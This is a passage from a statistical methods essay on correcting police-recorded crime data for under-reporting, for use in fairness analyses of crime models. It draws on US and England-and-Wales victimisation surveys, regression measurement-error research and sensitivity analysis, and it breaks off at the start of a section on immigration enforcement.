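According to *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), the survey covers about 240,000 people in 150,000 households in a typical year. The Census Bureau selects metropolitan areas and counties, then chooses addresses within them. It interviews everyone aged 12 or over at each chosen address every six months for three and a half years. One adult answers for the whole household about burglary, vehicle theft and other property crime.

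An interview starts with screening questions that mention particular weapons, places and kinds of offender to help people remember incidents. The questions ask people to mention an incident even if they are unsure it was a crime. Anyone who mentions one then answers a second questionnaire, the crime incident report, which BJS uses to classify the offence. The survey also records whether the police knew. A crime counts as reported if the victim or someone else, such as a witness or school official, told the police, or if officers were already at the scene.

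Each respondent gets a weight, so that the sample matches known population totals and makes up for people who did not take part. The reporting rate is then the weighted number of reported victimisations divided by the weighted number of all victimisations. For violence in 2024, per 1,000 people aged 12 or over, this was

11.2 / 23.3 = 48%

Only 11.6 of the remaining 12.1 were definitely unreported. The survey did not establish whether the police knew about the other 0.5, and the published rate in effect counts them as unreported. Excluding them would make the reporting rate about 49%. The difference is small here, but it could matter for a group with many missing answers.

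The way the survey counts and dates crimes matters when applying such a rate to police data. The survey counts two people robbed together as two victimisations but one incident, and in 2024 it estimated 6.7 million violent victimisations in 6.1 million incidents. A database with one row per incident may need a slightly different factor. The survey year also differs from the calendar year. Respondents describe the six months before the month of the interview, and BJS assigns every crime to the year of the interview, so the 2024 survey covers crimes from July 2023 to November 2024. Asher, in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, shows the effect on vehicle theft. Recorded thefts fell by almost 20% between the calendar years 2023 and 2024, but by only 7% between the periods that the 2023 and 2024 surveys cover.

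### Two years of correction factors

In 2024, the police knew about 48% of violent victimisations and 30% of property victimisations. Neither figure had changed significantly since 2023, but some rates for individual crimes had changed a lot. The table shows the correction factors implied by Tapp and Coen's rates, with a 95% range for the 2024 factor calculated from their standard errors.

| Crime | Reported, 2023 | Factor, 2023 | Reported, 2024 | Factor, 2024 | 95% range, 2024 |
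|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All violence | 44.7% | 2.24 | 47.9% | 2.09 | 1.88–2.35 |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46.0% | 2.17 | 23.6% | 4.24 | 2.67–10.3 |
| Robbery | 42.4% | 2.36 | 73.4% | 1.36 | 1.19–1.59 |
| Aggravated assault | 57.1% | 1.75 | 69.1% | 1.45 | 1.25–1.72 |
| Simple assault | 40.9% | 2.44 | 40.4% | 2.48 | 2.07–3.07 |
| All property crime | 29.9% | 3.34 | 30.5% | 3.28 | 3.06–3.53 |
| Burglary or trespassing | 42.7% | 2.34 | 40.7% | 2.46 | 2.14–2.88 |
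| Motor vehicle theft | 72.4% | 1.38 | 75.0% | 1.33 | 1.21–1.48 |
| Other theft | 24.8% | 4.03 | 25.4% | 3.94 | 3.60–4.35 |

Suppose a city records 1,000 rapes and 1,000 robberies in each of the two years. A developer who corrects each year's counts using that year's reporting rates will estimate that rapes rose from about 2,170 to 4,240 and that robberies fell from about 2,360 to 1,360. Yet the survey's estimates of total crime show no significant change in either offence. The developer's estimates change only because the estimated reporting rates changed, and those changes may not be real.

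In 2024 BJS was replacing its questionnaire, and it gave the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the other half. All the 2024 figures in the table come from the old version, which 109,341 people answered, compared with 226,480 in 2023 (Lohr 2025, *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*). Halving a sample raises its standard errors by about 40% if nothing else changes.

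A standard error can be converted into the number of randomly chosen crimes that would give a rate of the same precision. This number is p(1 − p)/SE², where p is the reporting rate and SE its standard error. For rape in 2024 it is 36, and for robbery 70. The actual number of crimes in the sample is larger, but the survey draws people in clusters and gives them unequal weights, which reduces precision.

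The change for rape is only just significant at the 95% level, at 2.1 standard errors. Tapp and Coen's table tests 18 overlapping crime categories, so about one should appear significant by chance even if no rate has changed. Asher thinks the smaller sample is the most likely reason for a similar jump in the reporting of serious violence (all violence except simple assault), from about half to 60%. The rise in robbery reporting is harder to dismiss as chance, at 3.7 standard errors. Still, a developer would do better to pool the two years than to rely on the latest year's factor for either crime.

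Broad categories give steadier factors, but those factors are wrong for most of the crime types within them. The factor for all property crime, 3.28, has the narrowest range relative to its size because ordinary theft, which victims seldom report, makes up about four fifths of the total. About three quarters of vehicle thefts are reported to the police, so multiplying the reported number by 3.28 would give nearly two and a half times the true number.

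### Black and white victims

Tapp and Coen also give the reporting rate for violence by the victim's race or Hispanic origin, with standard errors in brackets here:

| Victims | Reported, 2023 | Reported, 2024 | Factor, 2023 | Factor, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41.9% (2.48) | 48.0% (3.39) | 2.39 | 2.08 |
| Black | 55.7% (5.74) | 50.7% (7.18) | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| Hispanic | 47.8% (4.97) | 48.0% (7.21) | 2.09 | 2.08 |
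| Asian, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 29.3% (8.16) | 40.1% (11.34) | 3.41 | 2.49 |

For a comparison between groups, the ratio of their correction factors matters more than either factor alone. The Black factor divided by the white one is the same as the white reporting rate divided by the Black one, which gives 0.75 for 2023 and 0.95 for 2024. If the estimates for the two groups are independent, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

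√[(SE_B/c_B)² + (SE_W/c_W)²]

For 2023 this is √(0.103² + 0.059²) = 0.119, and the 95% range for the ratio is about 0.60 to 0.95. For 2024 it is 0.158, and the range is 0.69 to 1.29.

Both estimates are below 1, so the correction should raise the figures for Black victims by less than those for white victims. People often assume the opposite because they think Black victims trust the police less and therefore call them less. In 2023, the rate of violence reported to the police was 15.0 per 1,000 for Black people and 9.4 for white people, a difference of 60%. The rate of all violence, reported or not, was 26.9 and 22.5, a difference of 20%. Even if the police had recorded every reported crime, their data would therefore have exaggerated the gap in victimisation. A developer who scaled up the Black figures by more, on the assumption that Black victims report less often, would have exaggerated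 it further.

The evidence for this direction is not strong. In 2023 the gap in reporting rates was 13.8 percentage points, or 2.2 standard errors. In 2024 it was 2.7 points, well within the margin of error, and the 2024 range includes a Black factor 29% higher than the white one. The two years are consistent, since their ratios differ by only 1.2 standard errors. Averaging the ratios, with more weight on the more precise year, gives 0.82, with a range of 0.68 to 0.98. That range is a little too narrow because some of the same households took part in both years.

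The margin of error in one group's reporting rate is large enough on its own to undo a correction. The 2024 rate for Black victims is as precise as one from a random sample of about 48 crimes, with a 95% range of 14 points either way. In the burglary example, an error of 10 points in one district's rate left a false fairness gap as large as the one in the uncorrected records. For Asian and Pacific Islander victims, the equivalent sample is about 19 crimes, which is too few to support a separate correction factor.

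To know the Black–white ratio to within 10% either way, a developer would need to pool about six years of data as precise as those for 2023. But reporting changes over six years, so a precise pooled rate may not match the rate in any of those years. Tapp and Coen's long series implies that the police learned of about 51% of violent crimes in 2010, 41% in 2019, 40% in 2020 and 48% in 2024.

Most crime models serve a single city, and the survey provides even less information at that level. State estimates exist only for the 22 largest states, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *August 2025 Month in Review* (2025) describes them as three-year aggregates. Researchers can apply for restricted files that show where respondents live. The core survey files available this way cover 2005 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supporting Statement for National Crime Victimization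 Survey*. If a developer in Milwaukee, for example, uses the national reporting rate for Black victims, they are assuming that Black victims in Milwaukee report crimes at the same rate as those elsewhere, which cannot be tested with the national tables.

### Which victims report

Differences in the kinds of violent crime explain little of the 2023 gap in reporting rates between Black and white victims. Serious violence made up 46% of violence against Black victims and 37% of violence against white victims, and victims reported 51% of serious violence and 41% of simple assaults. If each kind of crime had the same reporting rate in both groups, the difference in mix would produce a gap of less than 1 percentage point, compared with the 13.8 observed. In 2024, the same calculation explains 1.8 of the 2.7 points. A finer breakdown of crimes might explain more.

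Whether a victim reports a crime depends heavily on the nature of the crime. In 2024, police learned of about 75% of violent crimes with a firearm, 60% of those that caused an injury and 40% of simple assaults. *Crime Victims' Decisions to Call the Police*, a research review by Xie and Baumer (2019), also treats the seriousness of the crime as one of the most consistent influences. A single correction factor per group assumes that reporting is constant within the group, so the assumption fails in every group for which the survey publishes a rate. A developer whose database records weapons and injuries can at least use separate rates for them, as in the example of severe and mild burglaries.

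Age makes a larger and steadier difference than race. The police learned of 23% of violence against 12-to-17-year-olds in 2023 and 22% in 2024, compared with 58% for people aged 65 or over in both years. The correction factors are therefore above 4 for the younger group and about 1.7 for the older group. If one racial group's victims are younger than another's, part of any difference in their reporting rates may be due to age. A single factor for all Black victims would be far too low for Black teenagers and probably too high for Black people aged 65 or over.

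Reporting rates by income show how unstable comparisons between smaller groups are. In 2023, victims in households earning under $25,000 reported 39% of violent crimes to the police, while those in households earning $25,000 to $49,999 reported 54%. A year later the order had reversed, to 56% and 43%. A developer who assumed in 2023 that the poorest victims were the least likely to call the police would have had to withdraw that claim a year later or explain the change.

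Research also gives little support to the common use of neighbourhood poverty as a stand-in for distrust of the police. Baumer (2002), in *Neighborhood Disadvantage and Police Notification by Victims of Violence*, linked the survey's respondents to data on the areas where they lived. Neighbourhood disadvantage did not significantly affect whether robberies and aggravated assaults were reported to the police. Simple assaults were reported less in both the most affluent and the most disadvantaged areas. On this evidence, a developer who raises the recorded counts of all poor districts would be right to do so for simple assaults in the very poorest districts, but wrong to do so for robberies. The developer would also miss the under-reporting of simple assaults in the wealthiest districts.

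Victims give reasons for not reporting that have little to do with group membership as such. Besides triviality and doubts about the police, Tapp and Coen list the view that the matter was private, fear of reprisal and reluctance to get the offender into trouble. The last two depend on who the offender was. A police database doesn't record this for crimes that never reached it, though it may for those that did.

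### Reported to police, recorded by police

The survey's reporting rate covers only the first step towards a label. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) presents the survey alongside national estimates from police records. A possible shortcut to c is to divide recorded crime by the crime that victims say the police knew about, which ought to give the recording rate, and then multiply this by the reporting rate.

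The recording rate for serious violence cannot be reliably estimated from these figures. In 2021 the survey found 2.9 reported victimisations per 1,000 people and police records contained 3.8 crimes, which would be a recording rate of 131%. In 2024 the survey figure was 5.3 and the police figure 3.7, or 70%. Police figures stayed between 3.7 and 4.0 throughout the decade, so almost all of the variation is in the survey rather than in recording practice.

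The two sources also count different things. Police data include homicides, crimes against businesses and crimes against people the survey does not cover, and police rates are per 1,000 residents of any age. Lohr notes that the two series for serious violence stayed close in most years from 2000 to 2019 and have diverged somewhat since 2020. Their closeness in the earlier period may have been partly due to differences that happened to cancel out.

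### People who were never interviewed

The published margins of error account for chance in drawing the sample. Lohr, a survey statistician, points out that they do not account for bias from people refusing to take part or for wrong answers from participants.

In 2024, 60% of eligible households took part, and 81% of the eligible people in them gave an interview. The combined response rate was 49%, the lowest in the survey's history and down from close to 90% in 1993. Response was lower among men, Hispanic people and those aged 12 to 24. Only about 40% of 18-to-24-year-olds responded, and this age group has the most victims in a typical year.

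The weights correct for the scarcity of young men in the sample, but not for any difference between the young men who answered and those who did not. In Rubin's terms, the weights assume that interviews are missing at random. They might not be, since someone who avoids officials may both turn away the Census interviewer and never call the police. The survey would then overstate the reporting rate, and the correction factor would be too small. If the people who were not interviewed suffered as much violence as the others but reported 38% of it instead of 48%, the overall rate would be 43% and the factor 2.34 instead of 2.09. Without any assumption about how often they reported, the overall rate could be from about 23% to 74%.

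Such a bias would affect a comparison between groups only if it differed between them. This is a particular worry for the Hispanic reporting rate, because Hispanic people were less likely to respond to the survey. In 2024 that rate looks identical to the white rate. The two may really be equal, or they may only appear so because of which Hispanic households agreed to be interviewed.

The survey also excludes, by design, children under 12, homeless people, prisoners, nursing home residents, people living on military bases and tourists from abroad. Police databases do include crimes against many of them, so a developer who multiplies every recorded assault by the survey's factor is applying it to people the survey doesn't cover. In a district with a large homeless population, they may be many of the recorded victims.

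Repeated crimes can also distort reporting rates. Some victims suffer so many similar incidents, often by the same person, that they cannot describe each one. The interviewer then records details of only the most recent incident, and BJS counts the series as the number of incidents the victim gives, up to 10. Suppose a partner assaults someone 40 times in six months and the police learn of only the last assault. The survey would count 10 assaults but have details of only the last. If BJS lets that incident represent all 10, the reporting rate for this victim is 100% instead of 2.5%. Such series made up 4.0% of violent victimisations in 2024, so they cannot shift the overall rate by much, though they could matter more for violence at home.

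### Forgotten crimes

People forget crimes and misremember dates. Someone may leave out a punch from five months ago, or include a burglary from eight months ago that should not count. Others remember a crime but choose not to mention it to the interviewer, as Lohr observes a victim of domestic violence may do.

Before the national survey began, researchers tested memory by taking victims' names from police files and interviewing those victims with a similar questionnaire. The best-known of these record checks took place in San Jose, California, and Turner published it as *San Jose Methods Test of Known Crime Victims* (1972). About 90% of the burglary victims interviewed mentioned the crime in the police file, compared with 81% for larceny, 76% for robbery, 67% for rape and 48% for assault. Among victims of violent crime, about three quarters of those attacked by a stranger mentioned it,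 but only 22% of those attacked by a relative did.

A survey that misses half of all assaults can still give the right reporting rate for correcting police records, provided that it misses reported and unreported assaults equally. Suppose the police know about 400 of 1,000 assaults. If victims mention half of each kind, the survey finds 200 reported assaults and 300 unreported ones, which gives the correct reporting rate of 40%. Dividing the police count of 400 by 0.4 then gives the true total of 1,000, while the survey's own count is only 500.

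Trouble starts when victims are more likely to mention the crimes that they reported. This is plausible, because a visit from the police makes an event memorable, and because the reluctance that kept a victim from calling the police may also keep them from telling an interviewer. Write r₁ for the share of reported crimes that victims mention in the survey and r₀ for the share of unreported ones. The survey then shows a reporting rate of

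c × r₁ / [c × r₁ + (1 − c) × r₀]

Suppose 1,000 assaults occur and victims report 400 of them to the police. If victims mention 50% of the reported assaults in the survey but only 25% of the unreported ones, the survey finds 200 reported and 150 unreported assaults. The estimated reporting rate is then 57% instead of 40%, and dividing the police count by that rate gives 700 assaults instead of 1,000.

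The San Jose study measured r₁, but neither it nor any other record check could measure r₀, because police files contain no unreported crimes. All the survey evidence on who reports also has a gap, because it covers only the crimes that people were willing and able to mention.

Differences in which crimes respondents mention could also distort the comparison between Black and white victims. Suppose both groups reported 41.9% of violent crimes in 2023, and white respondents mentioned reported and unreported crimes equally often. If Black respondents mentioned unreported crimes only 57% as often as reported ones, the survey would show the published rate of 55.7% for them. A developer who used the published rates would then estimate Black victims' risk at 25% too low relative to white victims'. There is no particular reason to expect a difference this large, but the survey's standard errors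 do not account for it, and a larger sample would shrink those errors without removing the bias. A sensitivity analysis should therefore vary each group's r₀ as well as its reporting rate within the published range.

### The new questionnaire

The old questionnaire dated from 1992 and still asked about stolen VCRs. BJS moved entirely to the new one in January 2025 and released the first estimates from it in October 2026 (Newsroom America, *Justice Department Releases First Victimization Estimates From Redesigned National Crime Victimization Survey*, 2026). *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives early results for 2025, with final ones due in 2027. Its tables show how much crime took place but not how much of it the police knew about, so the 2024 reporting rates from the old questionnaire are still the ones to use.

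In 2024, a random half of the sample answered each version of the survey, so comparing the two halves shows how much the measured crime rate depends on the questions. The new version found 28.7 violent victimisations per 1,000 people, 23% more than the 23.3 found with the old one. The rate for rape and sexual assault was 3.2 with the new version and 2.0 with the old, and the rate for simple assault was 18.8 compared with 14.4. Robbery was 2.2 in both, and aggravated assault was about the same. *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (Asher, 2026) notes that the differences were generally larger for crimes that victims report less often. Vehicle theft was an exception, because the new version found 41% more of it although most victims report it.

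We would expect Asher's pattern if the old questionnaire was more likely to miss unreported crimes than reported ones. If all the additional violence went unreported, the police would have known about 11.2 of 28.7 victimisations in 2024, or 39%, and the correction factor would be 2.56 instead of 2.09. If victims reported the additional crimes as often as the rest, the factor would stay at 2.09. New reporting rates, when BJS publishes them, will show which case is closer for the population as a whole.

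The new estimates will be harder to use for separate groups. Truman and Tapp warn that they are not comparable with the old ones, so a developer cannot simply add 2025 to a pooled rate for 2019 to 2024. Also, only 53% of households took part in 2025, and a lapse in federal funding stopped the interviews in October and November, so BJS raised the weights of the other interviews from the second half of the year by 50%. To join the old and new series for Black and white victims separately, a developer would have to estimate how much the new questions changed each group's reporting rate, and 2024 is the only year in which BJS used both versions nationwide.

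## Police-recorded crime in England and Wales: correction and sensitivity analysis

In England and Wales, the inspectorate HMICFRS audits police forces to measure how much reported crime they record, which American figures do not reliably show. *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026), a quality report by the Office for National Statistics, gives the results of the 2014 audit by offence. Forces recorded 89% of reported burglaries but only 67% of reported violence.

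The estimate for the first step, in which victims tell the police, comes from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which interviews about 31,000 people aged 16 or over. In the year to March 2026, the public reported around 42% of crimes of the types covered by both the survey and police records. Since forces recorded 94.8% of reported crime in 2025, the overall reporting rate is about 40% and the correction factor is 2.5.

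That factor is a national average, and recording varies between forces. OSR, the statistics regulator, notes that 17 of the 23 forces inspected in one programme recorded more than 90% of reported crime, and six of them more than 95%. Reporting by victims probably varies more, but the survey is too small to measure it for a neighbourhood, or for one ethnic group within a city. Criminologists have therefore worked out how an analysis is affected when recorded counts are too low by an unknown and uneven amount.

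### The survey's current standing

The survey has the status of accredited official statistics. Police-recorded crime lost that status in January 2014 over doubts about its quality, and only the figures on unlawful deaths have regained it. However, the survey's response rate fell from 70% in the year to March 2019 to 48% in the year to March 2026. ONS judges that the fall has had little effect on the reliability of its crime estimates, though it wants more analysis of non-response. In 2025 ONS described a move to a panel design, in which the same people are interviewed repeatedly. The move aimed to enlarge the sample and allow more detailed estimates.

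The latest ONS bulletin, published in October 2026, estimates 9.7 million incidents in the year to June 2026, including 4.5 million frauds. ONS prefers the police figures for robbery because the survey sample includes so few victims. The survey estimated 54,000 robberies, while the police recorded 57,193 robberies of personal property. As with serious violence in the United States, the two sources count different things, and dividing the police count by the survey estimate gives an impossible reporting rate of 106%. Recorded robberies of businesses rose by 67% in the same year, partly because the counting rules were clarified. A model trained on data from before and after the clarification would learn some of its effect as a rise in crime.

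### Errors that grow with the crime rate

Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Measurement Error in Regression Models Using Police Recorded Crime*, treat the error in police figures as multiplicative. In each area i, the recorded crime rate is the area's own reporting rate times the true crime rate:

Sᵢ = cᵢ × Yᵢ

If each crime has some chance of going unrecorded, areas with more crime will have more unrecorded crimes. But statisticians more often assume an additive error, whose size does not depend on how much crime there is.

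To check this, Pina-Sánchez and colleagues compared police and survey rates of vehicle theft, bicycle theft and residential burglary in 42 police force areas in the year to March 2012. The multiplicative model fitted better, with an AIC (a measure of fit on which lower is better) of −294 against −206. On average, the police recorded 34.7% of the crimes the survey estimated, with a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points. If these recording rates follow a normal distribution, 95% of forces recorded between about 20% and 49% of estimated crimes, which corresponds to correction factors from about 5 down to 2.

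The real spread is probably smaller than the observed spread. The survey interviewed about 1,100 people per force area, and they would have mentioned fewer than 90 of these crimes at the average rate of 0.08 per household. Sampling error alone would then produce a standard deviation of almost 4 points. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues call the observed spread an upper bound and use half of it in their simulations.

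They also compared American police counts of homicide with death records in 48 states. The police counts averaged 89.3% of the deaths, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so police may record a crime well on average but still very unevenly.

### What the error does to a regression

A regression estimates a slope, the amount by which an outcome changes when a predictor rises by one unit. Suppose crime is the outcome and the true relationship with a predictor x is

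Y = α + βx + e

where e is everything that x does not explain. If c is the same everywhere, multiplying through by c gives the regression on police data:

S = cα + cβx + ce

If the reporting rate c is the same everywhere, every slope is multiplied by c. With a reporting rate of 40%, a programme that prevents 10 crimes per 1,000 residents appears to prevent 4. If c varies randomly between areas, the slope is multiplied by the average c and becomes less precise.

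Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log S = log Y + log c

A constant c now changes only the intercept, and chance variation in c adds to the error term. The slopes, which now describe proportional changes in crime, are estimated correctly. In simulations by Pina-Sánchez and colleagues, the slopes stayed unbiased throughout and lost much precision only when police missed over 80% of crimes and recording was also very uneven. This is enough for a criminologist who wants to know whether unemployment raises crime, but not for someone predicting risk, because a model of logged counts still predicts 40 crimes where 100 occur.

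The bias runs the other way when crime is the predictor. Suppose that worry about crime, W, depends on the true rate:

W = α + βY + e

Since Y = S/c, the slope on recorded crime is β/c, which is 2.5 times the true slope β when the reporting rate is 40%. Random variation in c reduces this overstatement, because noise in a predictor weakens its estimated link with the outcome. In the simulations, the effects of crimes with reporting rates near 40% were overstated by up to 100%. With enough noise the two errors almost cancelled, but an analyst who does not know their sizes cannot rely on this.

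Logarithms remove the inflation here but leave the noise. The slope is multiplied by

Var(log Y) / [Var(log Y) + Var(log c)]

when crime is the only predictor and c varies independently of Y. With a reporting rate of about 40% and moderate variation between areas, the simulations understated the effect of logged crime by around 20%. The error also spread to a second predictor, perceived disorder, although the simulation added no error to it. Disorder and crime are correlated, so disorder took over some of the effect that the noisy crime rate had lost, and its slope was at least 10% too large. A developer who uses recorded crime as one feature among many should expect the same thing to happen to the other features.

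### When reporting follows deprivation

These results assume that c is unrelated to the predictors. Suppose instead that d measures deprivation, that log Y rises by β with each unit of d, and that the log of the reporting rate falls by δ. Adding the two gives

log S = constant + (β − δ)d + error

The regression estimates only β − δ, and no transformation of the police records can separate deprivation's effect on burglary (β) from its effect on reporting (δ). If each step up the deprivation scale raises burglary by 20% and lowers the reporting rate by 10%, recorded burglary rises by 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If the reporting rate falls by 17% instead, recorded burglary barely changes, and deprivation appears to have no effect. The same algebra applies to ethnic composition, or any other characteristic correlated with willingness to call the police.

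### The rcme software

In *Exploring the impact of measurement error in police recorded crime rates*, Pina-Sánchez, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2023) present rcme (Recounting Crime with Measurement Error), an R package for this situation. The analyst supplies the data, the regression and the name of the predictor of interest, along with a range of guesses for the average reporting rate and another for a risk ratio, D. D is the factor by which the reporting rate changes when the predictor rises by one unit. With an average rate of 45% and D = 1.1, areas where the predictor is one unit above average have a reporting rate of 49.5%. If D = 1, reporting is unrelated to the predictor.

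The package first runs the regression on the uncorrected police figures. Then, for each pair of guesses, it works out a reporting rate for every area, divides the recorded crime rate by it and runs the regression again. It returns all the adjusted slopes, with a plot, and the analyst judges which guesses are plausible. Because the package changes the data, not the estimation method, it works with any kind of regression.

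The published example concerns criminal damage in 982 London neighbourhoods in 2011. The predictor is collective efficacy, meaning trust between neighbours combined with a willingness to step in against crime. In the police figures, a neighbourhood one standard deviation higher in collective efficacy had 0.26 fewer offences per 1,000 residents, against an average of 2.71. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues tried five values of D from 0.9 to 1.1 and average reporting rates of 25%, 35% and 45%, the range they had found for criminal damage between 2011 and 2019. With a rate of 25% and D = 1, the true effect is about four times the unadjusted one, or roughly 1.04 fewer offences per 1,000 residents. Most of the other combinations also made the effect larger, and the researchers conclude that the finding appears robust.

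The conclusion is less robust at the lower end of D. The unadjusted slope is 9.6% of the average crime rate, so if the reporting rate also fell by about 10% with each standard deviation of collective efficacy, lower reporting could account for nearly all of the apparent fall in crime. By this rough calculation, the effect vanishes near D = 0.9, whether the average reporting rate is 25% or 45%. With D = 1.1 and a reporting rate of 25%, the effect would double again, to about 2 offences per 1,000. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues think values of D above 1 are more likely, since other studies link collective efficacy with more reporting. The conclusion therefore depends on evidence about D, while the average reporting rate, which is much easier to find, affects only the size of the effect. Similarly, when a developer compares groups, only differences between their reporting rates can reverse the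 comparison.

### How reliable the measures are by area

The rcme package ignores chance variation in reporting between areas. *Estimating the Reliability of Crime Data in Geographic Areas* (Brunton-Smith, Cernat and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that this is reasonable. The researchers treated both the survey and police records as imperfect, and used three measures of crime in each area from 2011 to 2019: crimes in police records, crimes that survey respondents had suffered, and the survey crimes that respondents had reported to the police. The data covered violence, burglary, vehicle crime and criminal damage in 42 police force areas and in 312 smaller community safety partnership areas, most of which match a local authority.

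Their model splits each logged crime rate into three parts:

measured rate = true rate of that crime + effect of the measure + random error

The analysis treats what the three measures have in common for a type of crime as its true rate. It treats what one measure has in common across all four types as an effect of that measure, which could arise if a police force records every type generously. The remainder is random error. Validity is the share of the variation between areas that comes from true rates, and reliability is the share that does not come from random error.

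For police records, random error made up 4.5% of the variation between force areas and the effect of the measure about 6%, so validity was around 90%. For the survey, random error made up 24% of the variation for crimes suffered and 35% for crimes reported. Averaged over all three measures, validity was 87% for vehicle crime, 83% for burglary, 71% for violence and 63% for criminal damage. Overall validity was 76% in the force areas and 62% in the smaller areas, and it declined somewhat over the period.

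Police records therefore miss most crime but rank large areas better than the survey does. Correcting each area's records with a reporting rate estimated from that area's survey data would lose this advantage. The estimated rate is recorded crime divided by the survey estimate, so dividing recorded crime by that rate simply returns the survey estimate, with all its random error. Local correction factors are useful only if they are based on something less noisy than the area's own interviews.

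The 90% also calls for some caution, because two of the three measures count only crimes that victims reported to the police. If people in one area call the police less, both measures fall, and the model may treat some of that fall as a lower crime rate. Even 6% of the variation amounts to a standard deviation a quarter as large as that of the recorded rates. Those differences would matter when comparing groups if they followed ethnic composition. Brunton-Smith and colleagues likewise say that most analyses can ignore random error, but not where undercounting may be associated with the variable of interest.

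### Smaller areas

Models that direct patrols or repairs often work street by street. Nobody knows the true number of crimes in a street, so Buil-Gil, Moretti and Langton (2022), in *The accuracy of crime statistics*, simulated both crimes and police data at small scales. They created 503,127 artificial residents of Manchester whose age, sex, ethnicity, education and other characteristics matched the 2011 census in each of 1,530 small areas. Using regressions fitted to the national crime survey, they then simulated which crimes each resident suffered and whether the police learned of them. They kept the 452,604 crimes that happened within a 15-minute walk of the victim's home.

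About 62% of crimes were unknown to the police at every scale, but the percentage varied more between smaller areas. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation that chance alone would produce if every crime had the same 38% probability of reaching the police and crimes were spread evenly over the areas.

| Type of area | Number | Range of share unknown | Standard deviation (points) | Expected by chance |
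|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output areas (about 125 households) | 1,530 | 49–74% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Lower layer areas (about 1,500 people) | 282 | 57–66% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Middle layer areas (about 7,200 people) | 57 | 61–65% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Wards | 32 | 61–64% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

For thefts of personal property, which are rarer, the standard deviation in the smallest areas was 12 points, and the share unknown ranged from 0% to 100%.

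Most of the pattern looks like chance, although Buil-Gil and colleagues attribute it to small areas being socially homogeneous, so that people who seldom call the police live close together. An output area has about 300 simulated crimes, and the share that reaches the police will vary randomly around its expected value. Single-area figures are therefore unreliable, and dividing by the city-wide rate would put the total about 36% too high in the best-reported output area and 31% too low in the worst. But chance errors do not favour any group, and training a model on many areas averages out much of the error.

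The simulation cannot show how large the real systematic differences are. It models reporting using eight characteristics, most of which had weak effects in the survey, and leaves out trust in the local police. Residents with the same characteristics are therefore equally likely to report a crime wherever they live. The simulated geography of crime also matches the real one only moderately. Across the 282 lower layer areas, the correlation between simulated crimes known to police and those recorded by Greater Manchester Police was 0.41, and for vehicle crime it was 0.12.

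### Borrowing from other areas

The step from a national survey to a Manchester street is a simple form of small-area estimation, a family of methods for places with too few respondents. The analyst fits a model of reporting to the whole survey, then applies it to the census profile of each area. A common refinement combines the prediction with the area's own interviews:

estimate = w × local survey rate + (1 − w) × model prediction

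The weight w is the variance of true rates around the model's predictions, divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance of the local rate. Suppose respondents in one area mention 12 crimes, of which the police knew about 3, and the model predicts a reporting rate of 40%. If true rates typically differ from the predictions by 5 points, w is 0.11 and the estimate is 38%. The local rate of 25% has little effect on the estimate, which is appropriate because it is based on only 12 crimes.

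The method estimates local reporting from the behaviour of similar people elsewhere. It assumes that a 30-year-old graduate in one district reports as often as a 30-year-old graduate in another, unless there are enough local interviews to show otherwise. This is a missing-at-random assumption in Rubin's sense, and it is least safe where a fairness correction most needs it. If a community has stopped calling the police because of something the local force did, a national model will give it an ordinary reporting rate. In the regressions by Buil-Gil and colleagues, being white made no statistically significant difference to whether the police knew of a crime, for any of the four crime types. Their estimates would therefore adjust little for ethnicity, even if reporting in Manchester did differ by ethnicity. Small-area estimates are useful as the centre of a range, but their published precision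 depends on the model being right.

### A range of rates instead of one

When nobody has measured the reporting rate for an area or group, the developer should repeat the whole analysis over a range of plausible rates and report all the results, because using a single rate hides the most important assumption. The developer should vary each group's rate separately and, where reporting may depend on severity or age, vary it within groups too.

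The two burglary districts, A and B, have recorded rates of 12% and 6%, and the classifier has a true false positive rate of 10% in both. Suppose the developer knows only that A's reporting rate lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and B's between 0.25 and 0.35. The table gives the corrected false positive rate in B minus that in A, in percentage points.

| | B's rate 0.25 | B's rate 0.30 | B's rate 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
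| A's rate 0.5 | 0.0 | +3.2 | +5.2 |
| A's rate 0.6 | −3.2 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| A's rate 0.7 | −5.2 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

A developer who uses the middle values finds no gap, but equally defensible guesses applied to the same records can produce a gap of 5.2 points in either direction. Because the sign changes within the table, there is no basis for an equalised odds penalty, which might push the classifier the wrong way. If every entry had been positive, the developer could have applied the penalty and reported how much its effect varied.

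The same ranges are more informative about risk. The true burglary rate lies between 17% and 24% in both A and B, so either district could have more burglary. Even if B's rate is at the bottom of that range and A's is at the top, B's risk is 71% of A's, compared with 50% in the uncorrected records. A city that allocates money for locks by recorded burglaries is therefore giving B too little under every combination in the range.

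## Immigration enforcement in the United States: when one group's reporting rate changes

A range of 0.25 to 0.35 for district B's reporting rate is useful only while the true rate stays inside it. Fear of the authorities can fairly quickly move just one group's rate outside such a range. The best evidence comes from Secure Communities, an American programme that used local arrests to find immigrants who could be deported.

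### Secure Communities

When American police book someone into a local jail, the person's fingerprints go to the FBI. Under Secure Communities, which began in 2008, the fingerprints also went to the Department of Homeland Security, and its agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could ask the jail to hold the person. The programme was aimed at people arrested for crimes, but many victims feared it too. Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024), in *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, cite a 2012 survey in which 44% of Latinos, and 28% of those born in the United States, said they were less likely to contact the police after a crime because officers might ask about their own or other people's immigration status.

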